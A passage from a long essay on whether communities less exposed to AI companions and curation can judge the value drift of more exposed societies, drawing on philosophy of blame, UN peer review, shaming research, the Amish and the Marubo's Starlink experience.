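In a 1753 letter, Benjamin Franklin described something close to this experiment. He wrote that Native American children brought up by colonists would go back to their own people for good after a single visit, and that colonists captured young by Native Americans and later ransomed by their families would slip away to rejoin their captors. The two groups had known the same two ways of life in opposite orders, and by his account both preferred the Native American one. But Franklin was passing on stories, and people are more likely to repeat the striking ones.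 Many captives, especially those taken as adults, were glad to come home.

Swapping the order doesn't help if one of the options is habit-forming. People who have just spent a year with it will not want to give it up, and people who had it the year before will want it back. People might prefer smoking to not smoking in both halves of the experiment, and smoking would then rank highly under Mill's rule because it is hard to stop.

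Asking people what they approve of, as well as what they choose, would help. In a 2002 survey of smokers in four countries, about nine in ten said they regretted having started, so most still had a standard by which smoking was a mistake. If companions change people's values along with their habits, as in the friendless country, users may feel no such regret.

Mill called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that dies from lack of use, and thought many people choose lower pleasures because they can no longer enjoy higher ones. He would count only judges who had remained equally capable of enjoying both. But someone has to decide who those judges are. If the villager disqualifies the widower because he prefers his companion, she assumes the answer the judges were supposed to give. He could just as easily disqualify her by saying that she has never learned to enjoy an evening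 she owes to no one.

### Critics with a foot on each side

The American political theorist Michael Walzer doubted that good critics need much distance from the society they criticize. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987) he defended the connected critic, who belongs to a society and holds it to values its members already profess. He contrasted the biblical prophets Jonah and Amos. Jonah comes to Nineveh as a stranger and can say little except that the city is wicked and will fall. Amos speaks to his own people about the covenant they claim to honour, and can tell them exactly how they have broken it.

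Connected critics understand their society, but value drift weakens their position, just as it weakens Herskovits's appeal to a people's underlying values. In the fifth year, a citizen could remind the others of what they used to say at weddings and funerals about the value of friends. By the thirtieth year, he would have to appeal to values that had survived, such as honesty or calm.

The American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described a different kind of outsider in "Learning from the Outsider Within" (1986). Black women who worked as domestic servants in white American households saw those families up close, often helped raise their children, and knew they would never belong. Collins thought this gave them a view of white society that its members lacked, and that Black women in sociology had a similar advantage over their colleagues.

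A woman from the village who comes to the capital to clean houses would be in such a position. She sees the widower every morning, hears him talk to his companion, and cannot afford one herself. Her independence comes partly from not having a companion, so she may lose it if a pay rise lets her afford one. Being excluded may also make her bitter and her verdict harsher than the facts justify, although her employers have their own reasons to think well of their lives.

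Whether such people escape the dilemma depends on how soon they understand the new life and how soon they absorb its values. The table uses invented figures and starts from a 0.50 probability of loss. Judges who don't understand the change say "loss" 60 times in 100, whether or not there was one. Judges who understand it and remain independent say "loss" 80 times in 100 after a real loss and 30 times in 100 otherwise. Those who have absorbed the new values say it 10 times in 100 either way.

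| Judge | Doesn't understand | Understands, still independent | Has absorbed the values | Probability after "loss" | Probability after "no loss" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant stranger | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Person with some years on each side | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Lifelong user | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The person with years on each side is the best witness here because, in most cases, people understood the change before it won them over. If companions won people over faster than people came to understand them, and the middle row were 50, 10 and 40 percent, a verdict of "loss" would raise the probability only to 0.53. Evans-Pritchard seems to have had time to understand the Azande before his own beliefs gave way. A product designed to please its users from the first evening might give them less time.

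Some evidence on how people judge after moving between societies comes from Tongan migrants to New Zealand. New Zealand admits a limited number of Tongans each year by ballot, so the winners and losers differ mainly by luck. Steven Stillman and colleagues compared them in *Miserable Migrants?* (2015). Migrants who looked back on their lives in Tonga thought that their welfare and the respect they enjoyed had risen. But when the researchers compared the migrants' ratings with those of people who had lost the ballot, welfare had not risen and respect had fallen. The migrants had probably begun to judge their old lives by new standards. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on people's memories of two societies, because the migrants had lived in both and their comparison still differed from the one with the ballot losers.

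Former members of strict religious groups also vary in how they look back. The American sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had chosen to leave the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God. He reported in 1984 that about two thirds felt wiser for the experience and fewer than one in ten felt duped by the group. Another American scholar, James Lewis, reported in 1986 that former members who had gone through "deprogramming", in which people hired by the family tried to argue them out of their beliefs, gave much more hostile accounts than those who had left without it. The deprogrammers may have taught them to see their past that way, or families may have hired deprogrammers in the worst cases.

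Selection affects the verdicts of leavers and joiners in opposite directions, because people who leave a community that bans companions are more likely to have disliked life there, and people who join it are more likely to have disliked life outside. A researcher who looks for converts in the community will also miss those who tried it for a winter and went home. Even those who stayed may no longer be able to see the world as they once did. The Stanford entry says that when ideological differences become too great, people lose the ability to take up another's perspective, including their own past selves'.

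Leavers and joiners can still be good witnesses when they say things that count against their own choice, because they have a motive to leave such things out. A man who left the village for the city, loves his companion and would never go back may still say that nobody has sat up with him through an illness since he left. A woman who gave up her companion to join the village may admit that it was kinder to her than her new neighbours are. Neither remark settles which life is better.

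## Who has the right to criticise another society, and to what effect?

Even if a villager understands the friendless country well, its citizens may tell her that its affairs are none of her business. They mean that she is in no position to criticise them, whether or not she is right. The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined replies of this kind in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). He started from a radio interview in which the Israeli ambassador to Britain said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen asked whether an Israeli official could properly say this to Palestinians, even if it was true.

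Cohen thought a person could blunt criticism by denying the act, by justifying or excusing it, or by challenging the critic's right to condemn it. The last comes in two forms. One is "look who's talking", as when Shapiro complains that Goldstein missed an evening at the club and Goldstein points out that Shapiro missed two the week before. The other is "you're involved in it yourself", which applies to a critic who ordered the act or sold the weapons for it. Even if either challenge succeeds, other people may still condemn the act.

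Someone who challenges a critic's standing can always be challenged in turn. A reply with the same main title, *Casting the first stone*, argues that anger drove Cohen's own condemnation of Israel and that he had no standing to make it. An argument about standing can go on like this for a long time without anyone returning to what was done.

### Hypocrisy, complicity and other people's business

Philosophers most often cite hypocrisy, complicity and having no stake in the matter as reasons someone lacks the right to blame. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* notes that they disagree about whether all three count.

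R. Jay Wallace, an American philosopher, argued in 2010 that blaming others commits people to examining their own conduct. Hypocrites skip this examination, which protects them from criticism they readily direct at others. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends a similar view, on which the right to blame depends on people being moral equals, and hypocrites implicitly deny that equality. A congregation would be hypocritical in this way if it condemned the friendless country while half its members kept companions hidden in the barn.

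Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, argues that complicity matters only as a sign that the critic doesn't hold the values she appeals to. He imagines two Nazi camp commanders who each order a guard to sound the alarm if prisoners escape. One believes in the camp. The other is secretly sabotaging it, and has picked the guard he thinks most likely to disobey. The guard sounds the alarm and the prisoners die. Both commanders were involved, but only the saboteur may blame the guard.

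Less-exposed communities can be complicit too. Suppose people in a poor village earn money by labelling training data for the companions. If they took the job because they could find no other work, and have always said the companions were a bad idea, then on Todd's view they may still criticise. The philosopher Matt King would probably be less lenient. He describes Charlie, who takes his dieting friend Linus to a restaurant next to a wonderful ice cream shop and then scolds him for having a scoop. King thinks Charlie may be badly placed to complain even if he did nothing wrong. Todd replies that if Charlie lacks standing, it is because his choice of restaurant shows he didn't care enough about the diet.

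A different challenge is harder for communities that are offline because they are poor. Some philosophers hold that people have no right to blame others for doing what they would have done themselves. If most of the villagers would buy a companion as soon as data became cheaper, the citizens can fairly say "you would do the same". Todd is inclined to accept this condition, but he thinks it applies partly because what critics would do reveals what they value now. A religious community that could afford companions and refused them is less open to this challenge.

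Former users can regain the right to criticise. Todd considers a man who abandoned his wife and baby at 25, later returned to them, and at 45 blames a younger man for doing the same. Todd thinks he may do so, as long as he doesn't pretend he can't understand it. Todd distinguishes this right from a reputation as a reliable moral judge, which takes longer to recover, just as a film critic who praised a terrible film has to earn back her readers' trust. For anyone using a former user's verdict as evidence, the reputation matters more than the right.

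Radzik (2012), in *On the Virtue of Minding Our Own Business*, observes that people tend to treat sex, personal vices and the treatment of friends and family as none of outsiders' business. Companions and friendships fall well within that area. Todd thinks this limits voicing blame but not feeling it, so the villager could disapprove in silence. Radzik thinks people should sometimes restrain even silent judgment. She also discusses John Stuart Mill's view that people may avoid someone whose vices harm only himself, and warn their friends about him, but may not set out to punish him or make a show of avoiding him. By analogy, the villagers could keep companions out of their own homes and tell their children why, but not organise a boycott of the country's cheese.

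### A verdict that blames nobody

All these conditions apply to blame, but someone can judge that a society has lost something of value without blaming anyone. If no one chose the change, there may be no one to blame. A doctor who smokes can tell a patient that his lungs have deteriorated since last year, and he would be foolish to ignore the X-ray because she smokes.

Blaming people in another society raises a further difficulty that loss verdicts avoid. *Moral Accountability and Social Norms* argues that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect each other to recognise the demands involved, and that shared social norms can make this possible. A citizen who grew up after friendship disappeared never shared the village's norm of keeping up with friends, so the villager would have no good reason to resent him. She could still keep the loss verdict without the blame, as she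 could without Harman's "ought".

A critic's hypocrisy can even make her verdict more informative. If the country that sells the companions admitted that they had harmed its customers, it would hurt its own business, and its refusal to give them to its own children would suggest that it was sincere. But there is reason to doubt the congregation with companions in the barn, because its members say that companions ruin lives and act as if they didn't believe it.

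A verdict without blame may still hurt. If the widower hears that his country has forgotten how to love, he will not feel much better for being told that it isn't his fault. Radzik quotes the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman's warning that "only a fine line" separates persuasion from harassment, particularly when many people share the critical opinion. People can take a remark from one villager as conversation, but they would find that hard if the same remark came from forty countries in a week.

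### When the strong judge the weak

Powerful societies have long judged weaker ones, often shamefully. First Nations on Canada's Pacific coast held potlatches, feasts at which hosts gave away property to mark marriages, deaths and the inheritance of titles. Missionaries and officials thought potlatches were wasteful and an obstacle to civilisation, and Canada banned them from 1885 until 1951. After a large potlatch in 1921, officials prosecuted people for dancing and giving presents, and let some avoid prison in return for masks and other treasures.

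In *Women and Gender in Islam* (1992), Leila Ahmed describes how Lord Cromer, who governed Egypt for Britain, condemned the veil as degrading to women while holding back the schooling of Egyptian girls. In England, he helped lead a league opposed to votes for women. His criticism was hypocritical, and it made things harder for Egyptians who disliked the veil for their own reasons, since they could now sound like the occupier.

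In both cases, much of the harm came from power. Without police to enforce their views, Canadian officials could have disapproved of potlatches for sixty years and hurt few people. A village that pities the friendless country cannot ban that country's companions, so the objection from colonial history loses most of its force when the weaker party judges the stronger. The powerful also usually gain from a low opinion of those they rule, whereas the village gains little from its pity.

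The objection remains, though. Many philosophers think only someone with power can show tolerance, and Radzik contrasts this with minding one's own business, which anyone can do. In her example, the servants in a manor house cannot stop their employers' misconduct, but they can still listen at keyholes and enjoy feeling superior. Some members of a weak community also have power over others. A priest who collects the village's condemnation of companions may use it mainly against a sixteen-year-old girl who wants one.

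Less-exposed communities may also have a stake, because AI systems are used outside the societies that build them. Sahoo argues that systems trained mostly on English-language, Western material represent Indigenous languages and oral traditions poorly. When companies deploy these systems worldwide, the argument goes, Indigenous culture becomes harder to make a living from, less visible and less well supported by technology, even though nobody has tried to suppress it. The mechanism is plausible, but Sahoo presents no measurements, and the work cited for it is a 2013 book that long predates today's chatbots.

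If this is right, the villagers can say that the country's companions are in their schools, which is certainly their business. But this gives them more of a stake in the exported companions than in how the country's citizens spend their evenings at home. The stake that strengthens their claim to be heard may also make their verdict weaker evidence, because people who want fewer foreign companions in their schools have a reason to call the companions harmful.

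### From information to a veto

The exposed society could treat the villagers' verdict only as information. This requires only evidential standing. The society keeps full control, and people who want to govern themselves well have reason to look at relevant evidence. However, a government can ignore the findings or quote them only when they suit it. The villagers also give their time to interviewers and may get nothing in return.

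A stronger arrangement would let outsiders' verdicts trigger a review. The society would have to investigate the change and answer in public, but could still conclude that nothing was wrong. The number of verdicts needed should depend on how bad a false alarm would be. Suppose five outsiders judge independently and, like the outsider in the earlier example, each says "loss" after 80 in 100 real losses and 50 in 100 harmless changes.

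| "Loss" verdicts required | Chance of reaching that number after a real loss | Chance after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 94% | 50% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 74% | 19% |
| All 5 | 33% | 3% |

Three condemnations out of five might be enough to justify a review, since an unnecessary one costs some money and annoys some officials. Three would be far too few for a ban, because half of all harmless changes would be banned. Requiring all five would spare nearly all the harmless changes but miss two thirds of the real losses. If the judges share a prejudice, they will condemn the same harmless changes, and the figures in the last column will be too low.

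Outsiders could also have a seat in the body that decides. The argument for this is strongest when a decision's effects cross borders, because people affected by a decision have a claim to take part in it. Members of the body can also correct misunderstandings as they arise, which survey respondents cannot. The exposed society can reasonably object that its citizens will live under the rules, pay for them and can vote out those who make bad ones, while the outsiders go home. Delegates who stay in the capital long enough to be useful may also pick up its values.

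A veto goes further, and its merits depend almost entirely on what it covers. Villagers who refuse to let foreign companions into their own schools are governing themselves. A similar principle appears in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), under which states should seek Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. A veto over life inside the friendless country would be harder to defend, since slaveholding societies with such a veto over their neighbours would have used it against abolition.

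The citizens' claim to govern themselves is weaker in one respect, because they did not collectively decide to give up friendship, so an outsider who questions the change is not overruling a decision. But the claim also covers what happens next. A people may choose a life that is worse by any reasonable standard, and an outsider with excellent evidence of this has a reason to tell them but no right to choose for them.

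### States that review one another

Governments already accept something like a scheduled review by outsiders. Under the Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, the UN Human Rights Council reviews every member state's human rights record about once every five years. The state submits a report, and the UN human rights office adds a compilation of UN findings and a summary of submissions from charities, Indigenous organisations and others. Any other member state may then comment and make recommendations in a session of about three and a half hours. The state under review says which recommendations it supports and which it "notes", meaning that it does not accept them.

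States have supported roughly three quarters of the recommendations, but many require little of them, such as continuing an existing programme, and supporting a recommendation is not the same as carrying it out. The procedure also depends on states' willingness to take part. Israel did not attend its scheduled review in January 2013, though it took part later that year, and the United States did not attend its own in November 2025.

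Politics affects what the reviewers say. The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten analysed recommendations from the review's early years and found that states criticised their strategic partners less harshly but were more willing to accept criticism from them. Terman likewise writes in Public Seminar that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work.

The review has two gaps as a model for judging value drift. First, only governments speak, so a village would depend on its foreign ministry or on a paragraph in the summary of submissions. Second, reviewers measure each state against the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the treaties it has ratified. No country has signed a treaty promising to value friendship, so a reviewer of the friendless country would have no agreed text to cite.

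### Criticism that makes people dig in

Criticism can be correct and still make things worse. Terman's 2023 book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* draws on data from many countries, survey experiments and a detailed study of Iran. According to Keen's (2025) review, also titled *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman found that worldwide outrage over stoning led Iranian officials to defend the stoning law as essential to their religious authenticity and independence. In 2014, the United States threatened Uganda with sanctions over its anti-homosexuality bill. The Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda said that President Obama's public threat was the reason President Museveni signed it. That is one observer's opinion, and Museveni had other reasons to sign.

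Citizens of powerful countries react in much the same way. Americans in Terman's survey experiments largely approved of international human rights criticism unless it targeted the United States, in which case it made them less willing to mobilise for human rights. So criticism from a weak critic may be less threatening without being better received. A shared history can also make criticism less welcome. *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview published by CISAC, a Stanford research centre, describes states with strong populist movements as especially hostile to pressure from an old adversary, such as a former colonial power.

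In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) notes that some experiments found that foreign criticism made people more critical of their own government, while others, in countries from China to Israel, found the reverse. All of these experiments showed people the criticism whether or not they wanted to see it. Gruffydd-Jones therefore asked internet users in China whether they would pick a news item in which Americans harshly criticised China's early handling of COVID-19, and measured the criticism's effect separately on those who would and those who wouldn't.

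Less nationalist people were more likely to choose the story, and reading it had little effect on them. Among those who had not chosen it, reading it significantly increased support for the government and the country in general, but had little effect on satisfaction with how the government had handled COVID-19. They seem to have rallied to their country without changing their minds about the policy.

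As an invented example, suppose that 30 percent of citizens would choose to read the villagers' verdict and are unaffected by it, while reading it raises support for the government by 10 points among the other 70 percent. Average support then rises by 7 points if everyone has to read the verdict, but doesn't change if only the willing read it. The outcome therefore depends on who controls the news. Gruffydd-Jones argues in earlier work that authoritarian governments deliberately pass on selected foreign criticism so that citizens think about defending the nation instead of about the victims. In the friendless country, recommendation systems would decide who saw the verdict, and a system built to hold attention might well show it to the people most annoyed by it.

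This also affects how researchers should read self-endorsement. If they survey the country in the month after a foreign panel condemns it, some of the approval they record will be defiance. A survey taken before the condemnation would better show what people think of their companions.

Silence can also do harm. Keen, who studied the Sudanese famine of the late 1980s, writes that reluctance to shame the government did great damage and that eventual public exposure helped to end the famine. He thinks shaming changes behaviour only under rather specific conditions, including shared values, respect for the critic, and mildness. Villagers can be mild and may earn respect, but if the other society's values have drifted far enough, they may have few shared values left to appeal to. They probably have the best chance of influencing citizens who would choose to listen.

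### Sahoo's guaranteed seats

Sahoo's proposal would give cultural communities formal power before a change is complete. Each jurisdiction would have permanent citizen assemblies, whose members would be drawn by lot and rotated. Indigenous communities, linguistic minorities and diaspora groups would have guaranteed seats in proportion to their "cultural stake, not their electoral weight". The assemblies would set binding priorities for AI in culture. Regulators would have to build these into their rules, and courts could review the priorities for violations of basic rights.

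Companies would need permission before launching a new class of cultural AI, and would have to show that it was safe. For AI companions, Sahoo imagines one assembly worrying about emotional dependence and another about the decline of support from relatives. If any of Sahoo's measures of human influence on culture fell by more than a margin set by the assembly, that would trigger a review, and the company would again bear the burden of proof. Above the assemblies, a transnational body would weight its members by cultural diversity instead of wealth or skill in AI. It could recommend a coordinated halt to risky applications.

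Most of these seats would go to people inside the exposed society, who are outsiders only to the extent that their communities have kept away from AI curation. It is unclear whether the seats would change any decision. Suppose an assembly has 100 members, 20 of them from less-exposed communities, and needs a two-thirds majority. If the other 80 were content, the 20 could neither pass a restriction on companions nor block their approval. Sahoo would let communities opt out of general rules that conflict with their values, which might protect the 20 and their relatives but would leave the rest of the country unchanged.

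Nobody has tried the scheme. Sahoo offers formal propositions to support it, describes them as proof of concept, and leaves validation to future work. One is that a new class of AI application does no cultural harm while it awaits permission, which is true simply because it is not in use. The propositions also assume enforcement that many states could not provide. Sahoo acknowledges that organised interests could capture the assemblies, and that asking for a community's values may freeze values its members are still arguing about.

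The proposal gives no method for measuring a cultural stake or for weighting countries by diversity. If votes were weighted by number of languages, Papua New Guinea, which has more than 800, would have a larger vote than China or all of Europe. Its government would presumably cast that vote, and the speakers of most of those languages might never hear about it.

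## What have less-exposed communities said about more exposed ones?

People from less-exposed communities have commented on richer and more powerful societies for centuries, but Europeans invented some of the most popular comments. For each comment, it helps to ask who spoke, who wrote the words down, and what the speaker knew about the society.

### Outsiders whom Europeans invented

In *Persian Letters* (1721), the French philosopher Montesquieu imagined two Persians, Usbek and Rica, writing home from Paris. Rica reports that the king of France is a great magician because he can persuade his subjects that a piece of paper is money. Usbek deplores tyranny but has eunuchs guard his own wives in Isfahan. The book is openly satire, and it shows what a Frenchman could notice about France by pretending to be foreign. Montesquieu was therefore a connected critic, in Walzer's sense, rather than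 an outsider.

The German writer Erich Scheurmann, who had spent some time in Samoa around the start of the First World War, presented *The Papalagi* (1920) as the speeches of Tuiavii, a Samoan chief who had supposedly toured Europe. The linguist Gunter Senft called Tuiavii a fake in 1999, and scholars generally agree that Scheurmann wrote the speeches himself. In them, Tuiavii pities white people for living in stone boxes and chopping the day into minutes. He also complains that newspapers give everyone the same thoughts each morning, until all heads become one head, which closely resembles a complaint about AI curation. Readers who made the book a bestseller in West Germany in the 1970s were reading a German's opinion of Europe, so the speeches don't give independent support to Europe's own critics.

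People still invent outsiders, and Amish America's *Amish Instagram Influencer “Melanskia” Isn’t Real* describes one, an AI-generated woman in Amish dress who gives health advice to 300,000 followers. Honest writers also speculate about what outsiders would do. In Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026), the writer drives through Indiana and wonders what the Amish would do about AI.

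### How much of Adario was Kandiaronk?

In 1703 the baron de Lahontan, a French officer who had served in Canada and then deserted, published a set of dialogues between himself and a Wendat (Huron) man called Adario. Adario argues that the French need judges and prisons only because they quarrel over who owns what. He calls money "the devil of devils".

Historians have long connected Adario with Kandiaronk, a Wendat statesman who helped bring about the Great Peace of Montreal and died during the negotiations in 1701, but most treated Adario's speeches as Lahontan's own. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and archaeologist David Wengrow argued that the speeches are largely Kandiaronk's. Lahontan knew him and claimed to have worked from notes. Other Frenchmen described Kandiaronk as a brilliant talker who debated at the governor's table. Graeber and Wengrow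 also think he may have visited France with a Wendat delegation in 1691, though the evidence is circumstantial.

The best evidence of what less-exposed communities said comes from records kept by outsiders. Gabriel Sagard, a friar who lived among the Wendat in 1623 and 1624, wrote that they were shocked to hear how many beggars France had, and that they blamed this on a lack of charity. Missionaries had come to convert the Wendat and had little reason to make them sound wiser than Christians.

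The historian David A. Bell, a sharp critic of the book, replied that European authors had used foreign characters to criticize their own societies since antiquity. Adario's objections to Christianity also resemble those of European freethinkers. Lahontan had lost his career and his family's estate, so he had his own grievances to express.

The theological arguments in the dialogues are probably mostly Lahontan's, while people who never met him support the remarks about property and poverty. So there is fair evidence that some Wendat thought badly of French greed, even if Kandiaronk never spoke a line of the dialogues. But the Wendat who condemned France for its beggars had heard about them from a friar and had not seen France. They were also comparing France with their own country, not with an earlier France, so they were not judging that France had lost something.

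### A shaman speaks into a tape recorder

The authorship of *The Falling Sky* is far better documented. Its narrator, Davi Kopenawa, is a shaman and political leader of the Yanomami, who live in the forests of northern Brazil and southern Venezuela. In 1989, when tens of thousands of gold miners had invaded Yanomami land, he asked the French anthropologist Bruce Albert to help carry his words to white people. Albert had worked with the Yanomami since the 1970s and spoke their language. He recorded Kopenawa over roughly a decade, transcribed and translated the tapes, cut repetitions and arranged the rest into chapters. The book came out in French in 2010 and in English in 2013.

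Albert explains this process in a long postscript and acknowledges his own presence behind the book's "I". The order of the chapters is therefore Albert's, and a reader cannot tell from the translation how much Kopenawa emphasized each remark on the tape. But Kopenawa certainly exists, held these views and wanted people to hear them.

The Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa calls white people the people of merchandise. He says they love their goods so much that their thoughts fill with smoke and they forget. They need paper to remember anything, he says, and they sleep deeply but dream only of themselves. When he visited New York in 1991, he noticed how near the poor lived to the towers of the rich and wondered why the rich did nothing for them. The missionary Gabriel Sagard recorded a similar complaint from the Huron about the French in the early seventeenth century.

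Kopenawa was very familiar with some of the people he judged. Missionaries taught him to read, outsiders brought an epidemic that killed much of his family, and he later worked as an interpreter for Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency. As a young man he tried for a time to become white. He knew miners and officials much better than he knew New Yorkers, whom he met on a short trip.

Unlike the Wendat, Kopenawa comes close to judging that the other society has lost something of value. He says that white people's ancestors once lived in forests like his, and that they lost the words of their elders as they came to want more and more goods. He could not have observed this. He seems to have inferred it from the effect of merchandise on people he knew, including young Yanomami who wanted what the miners had. His account is still useful, but it is better evidence about the Amazon in the 1980s than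 about medieval Europe. He was also trying to save his people's land, and a harsh portrait of those taking it served that purpose.

### How the Amish decide on a technology

The Amish, a Christian group of Swiss and German origin who live mainly in the United States, have made judging technology a regular part of church life. Each church district, a few dozen families who worship together, has rules called the *Ordnung* that cover things from hats to tractors. Twice a year, before communion, the ministers go through the rules with the baptised members, women included, and ask whether they agree. If the disagreement is serious, the district may put off communion until it has settled the matter.

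A new device often reaches an Amish community before there is any rule about it. In *Lessons of Amish Hackers*, Kelly (2010) describes enthusiasts who try the device while the rest of the community watches how it affects their families, and who are expected to give it up if the bishop decides against it. The results differ by place. Some 2,600 Amish churches each decide for themselves, according to Erik German's New York Magazine article *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026).

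This procedure makes value drift easier to notice, because a district votes while most members still live the old way. But members may be reluctant to vote against ministers who are also their neighbors.

Amish people give religious and social reasons for limiting technology. The scholar Donald Kraybill explained in a Michigan Public broadcast (2013) that they see themselves as pilgrims on the way to heaven, who should not become too involved in the world. A man named John, who works a computerised saw, gave a more practical reason in a newspaper report quoted in Amish America's *NYT*: "Not using cars is a way of keeping us together." Amish leaders told Ems they worried that new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose (*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*).

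All of these are reasons for the Amish to refuse something. John did not say that cars had driven his neighbours apart, though he may well think so. Politeness may also keep Amish people from telling a researcher what they think of everyone else. The same broadcast included a deli owner who would love to have accounting software. He gave only his first name, because some communities regard giving a full name in the media as showing off or claiming to speak for all Amish.

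### Calling a chatbot from a flip phone

German visited Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people of any U.S. county. He met several members of the Wengerd family who use chatbots, mostly for work. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, had also asked one to help with a Valentine's note to his wife, Mary Ellen. She found the note too eloquent to be his and teased him about it, but still seemed touched.

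Daniel had helped his congregation decide to forbid smartphones and social media, and to allow flip phones and a religiously filtered internet. These rules excluded the devices on which most people encounter AI, but they didn't prevent its use. Lewis Wengerd, 21, called 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone when he needed to research an excavating machine and had no computer at hand.

Few of the county's Amish appear to have tried generative AI, though the headlines suggest a mass conversion. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* relays the estimates of Marcus Yoder, a local historian, who thinks that fewer than half of the county's Amish have internet access and that fewer than a tenth of those with access have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000 people, that makes fewer than 2,000, or under 5 percent. These figures are based on Yoder's guesses, and nobody has done a survey.

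The most thoughtful judgment came from John Wengerd, a 19-year-old chicken salesman. Harrison Dupré quotes him in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* as saying that he cannot lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, so "the times when I'm vulnerable it's not at my fingertips". When he goes home, he rides a horse or feeds chickens. He is talking about himself, but his remark implies that people who do have a chatbot in bed can turn to it when they are vulnerable. He has used a chatbot himself but goes home each evening to a house without one, so he has some understanding of the technology and some independence from it.

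In a comment on Amish America's post, a reader called Mary, who wrote that she was Amish, said she had never heard of the telephone number. She also pointed out that the husband's beard in the AI-generated pictures of an Amish couple was brown, though the article called it grey, and that the wife's cap was wrong. Mary knew her subject well, though her corrections are only a modest judgment of AI-made culture.

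### The Marubo argue about the internet

The Marubo, about 2,000 people in the Javari Valley of western Brazil, got satellite internet from SpaceX's Starlink service in September 2023. Jack Nicas of The New York Times visited in April 2024 and published his report that June. The full text, reprinted in the NZ Herald, quotes Marubo people by name on the internet's benefits and harms, including several who describe both.

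| Speaker | For the internet | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tsainama Marubo, 73 | "Please don't take our internet away" | Young people have grown lazy and are less interested in making dyes and jewellery |
| Enoque Marubo, 40, who helped to bring the antennas | Faster rescue after snake bites; it has already saved lives | At first it disrupted the daily routine, in villages where people must hunt, fish and plant to eat |
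| Alfredo Marubo, head of a rival association | | Relatives stop talking, oral history may be lost, and young men share pornography |
| Kâipa Marubo, father of three | It helps to educate his children | His sons may imitate violent games |

The leaders responded by limiting the connection to two hours in the morning, five in the evening and all of Sunday. Some also asked for it to be turned off during meetings, and one said he didn't want people posting in chat groups and "taking my words out of context".

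Part of what the elders disliked was AI curation in the strict sense. Teenagers at the meetings were scrolling through Instagram and Kwai, a Chinese-owned video app, and recommendation systems choose much of what such apps show. Tsainama said that things had got worse with the internet, but then asked to keep it. Like the smokers who regret having started, she still judged by the older standard, which a villager who is twenty in 2050 may not have.

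She was also judging her own people. She hinted at an opinion of more exposed societies only when she remarked that the young were "learning the ways of the white people", which she did not mean as praise.

Alfredo and Enoque were political rivals before the antennas came, and each man's view of the internet also reflects his view of the other. Alfredo reported to the authorities that the activist and the donor who delivered the antennas had entered Indigenous territory without proper permission. Enoque declared Alfredo unwelcome at the meetings. An interviewer who met only one of them would have mistaken his view for that of the Marubo as a whole.

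Nicas exaggerated the Marubo's isolation when he wrote of "a tiny, closed civilisation" opening suddenly to the world. In 404 Media's *‘Remote’ Amazonian Tribes Have Been Using the Internet for a Long Time*, the anthropologist Javier Ruedas explains that many Marubo families keep a second home in a river town, where their children go to school and go online. The Marubo used Orkut, a social network that closed in 2014, and then moved to Facebook. In 2009, their elders were already worrying about pornography and too much time on devices. The Marubo of early 2023 are therefore not an unexposed baseline, since their exposure began more than a decade earlier.

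### How a complaint turned into a headline

Alfredo's worry about pornography took up a small part of a long article, but within days it was most of what many outsiders had heard about the Marubo. TMZ, an American entertainment site, claimed that Starlink had left a remote tribe "addicted to porn", and the New York Post ran a similar headline. According to Xataka On's *The New York Times Wrote About an Indigenous Tribe’s Exposure to the*, the Times later counted more than 100 websites that had made the false claim and published a second article by Nicas to deny it.

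The two rivals now both objected to the claims. Lacort reports in *An Amazon Tribe That Recently Gained Access to the Internet Has Been* that Enoque called them false and disrespectful of his people's autonomy, while Alfredo warned of irreversible damage to people's image. Alfredo also accused the Times of dwelling on the negative side, although he had earlier shared its article with pride.

In May 2025 the tribe, Enoque and the Brazilian activist Flora Dutra sued the Times, TMZ and Yahoo for defamation in Los Angeles, asking for at least 180 million dollars from each. They said the Times had portrayed the Marubo as unable to cope with the internet. GZH's *Aldeia do Amazonas processa New York Times alegando que indígenas foram retratados* (2025) reports that they also said the coverage made Enoque and Dutra look responsible for bringing in sexual material, and that this had hurt health and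 education projects. They said Nicas had accepted an invitation to stay in the village for a week but left within 48 hours. Nicas wrote that he had spent a week with the Marubo. Both accounts could be true, since the Marubo live in many villages.

The plaintiffs dropped Yahoo from the case on 9 September 2025. A week later Judge Tiana Murillo dismissed the claims against the Times and TMZ under a California law that protects speech on public issues. According to the Associated Press's *Judge Dismisses Indigenous Amazon Tribe’s Lawsuit Against The New York Times* (2025), she rejected the claim that the Times had falsely implied that Marubo youth were addicted to pornography, but declined to decide whether the coverage was insensitive or disparaging. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they would consider further steps in California or before international human rights bodies, but there seem to be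 no reports of an appeal.

TMZ (2025) had also argued in its court papers that a large group cannot sue over statements about the group. That rule protects ordinary public debate but leaves a small people with little recourse when a false story is about all of them. It also gives people in Alfredo's position a reason to keep quiet. He told a visitor frankly what troubled him about his own community, and strangers on several continents laughed at it. Other elders may now avoid such criticism when researchers ask about the internet, and talk about a safer subject such as snake bites.

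### What Indigenous organisations ask of AI

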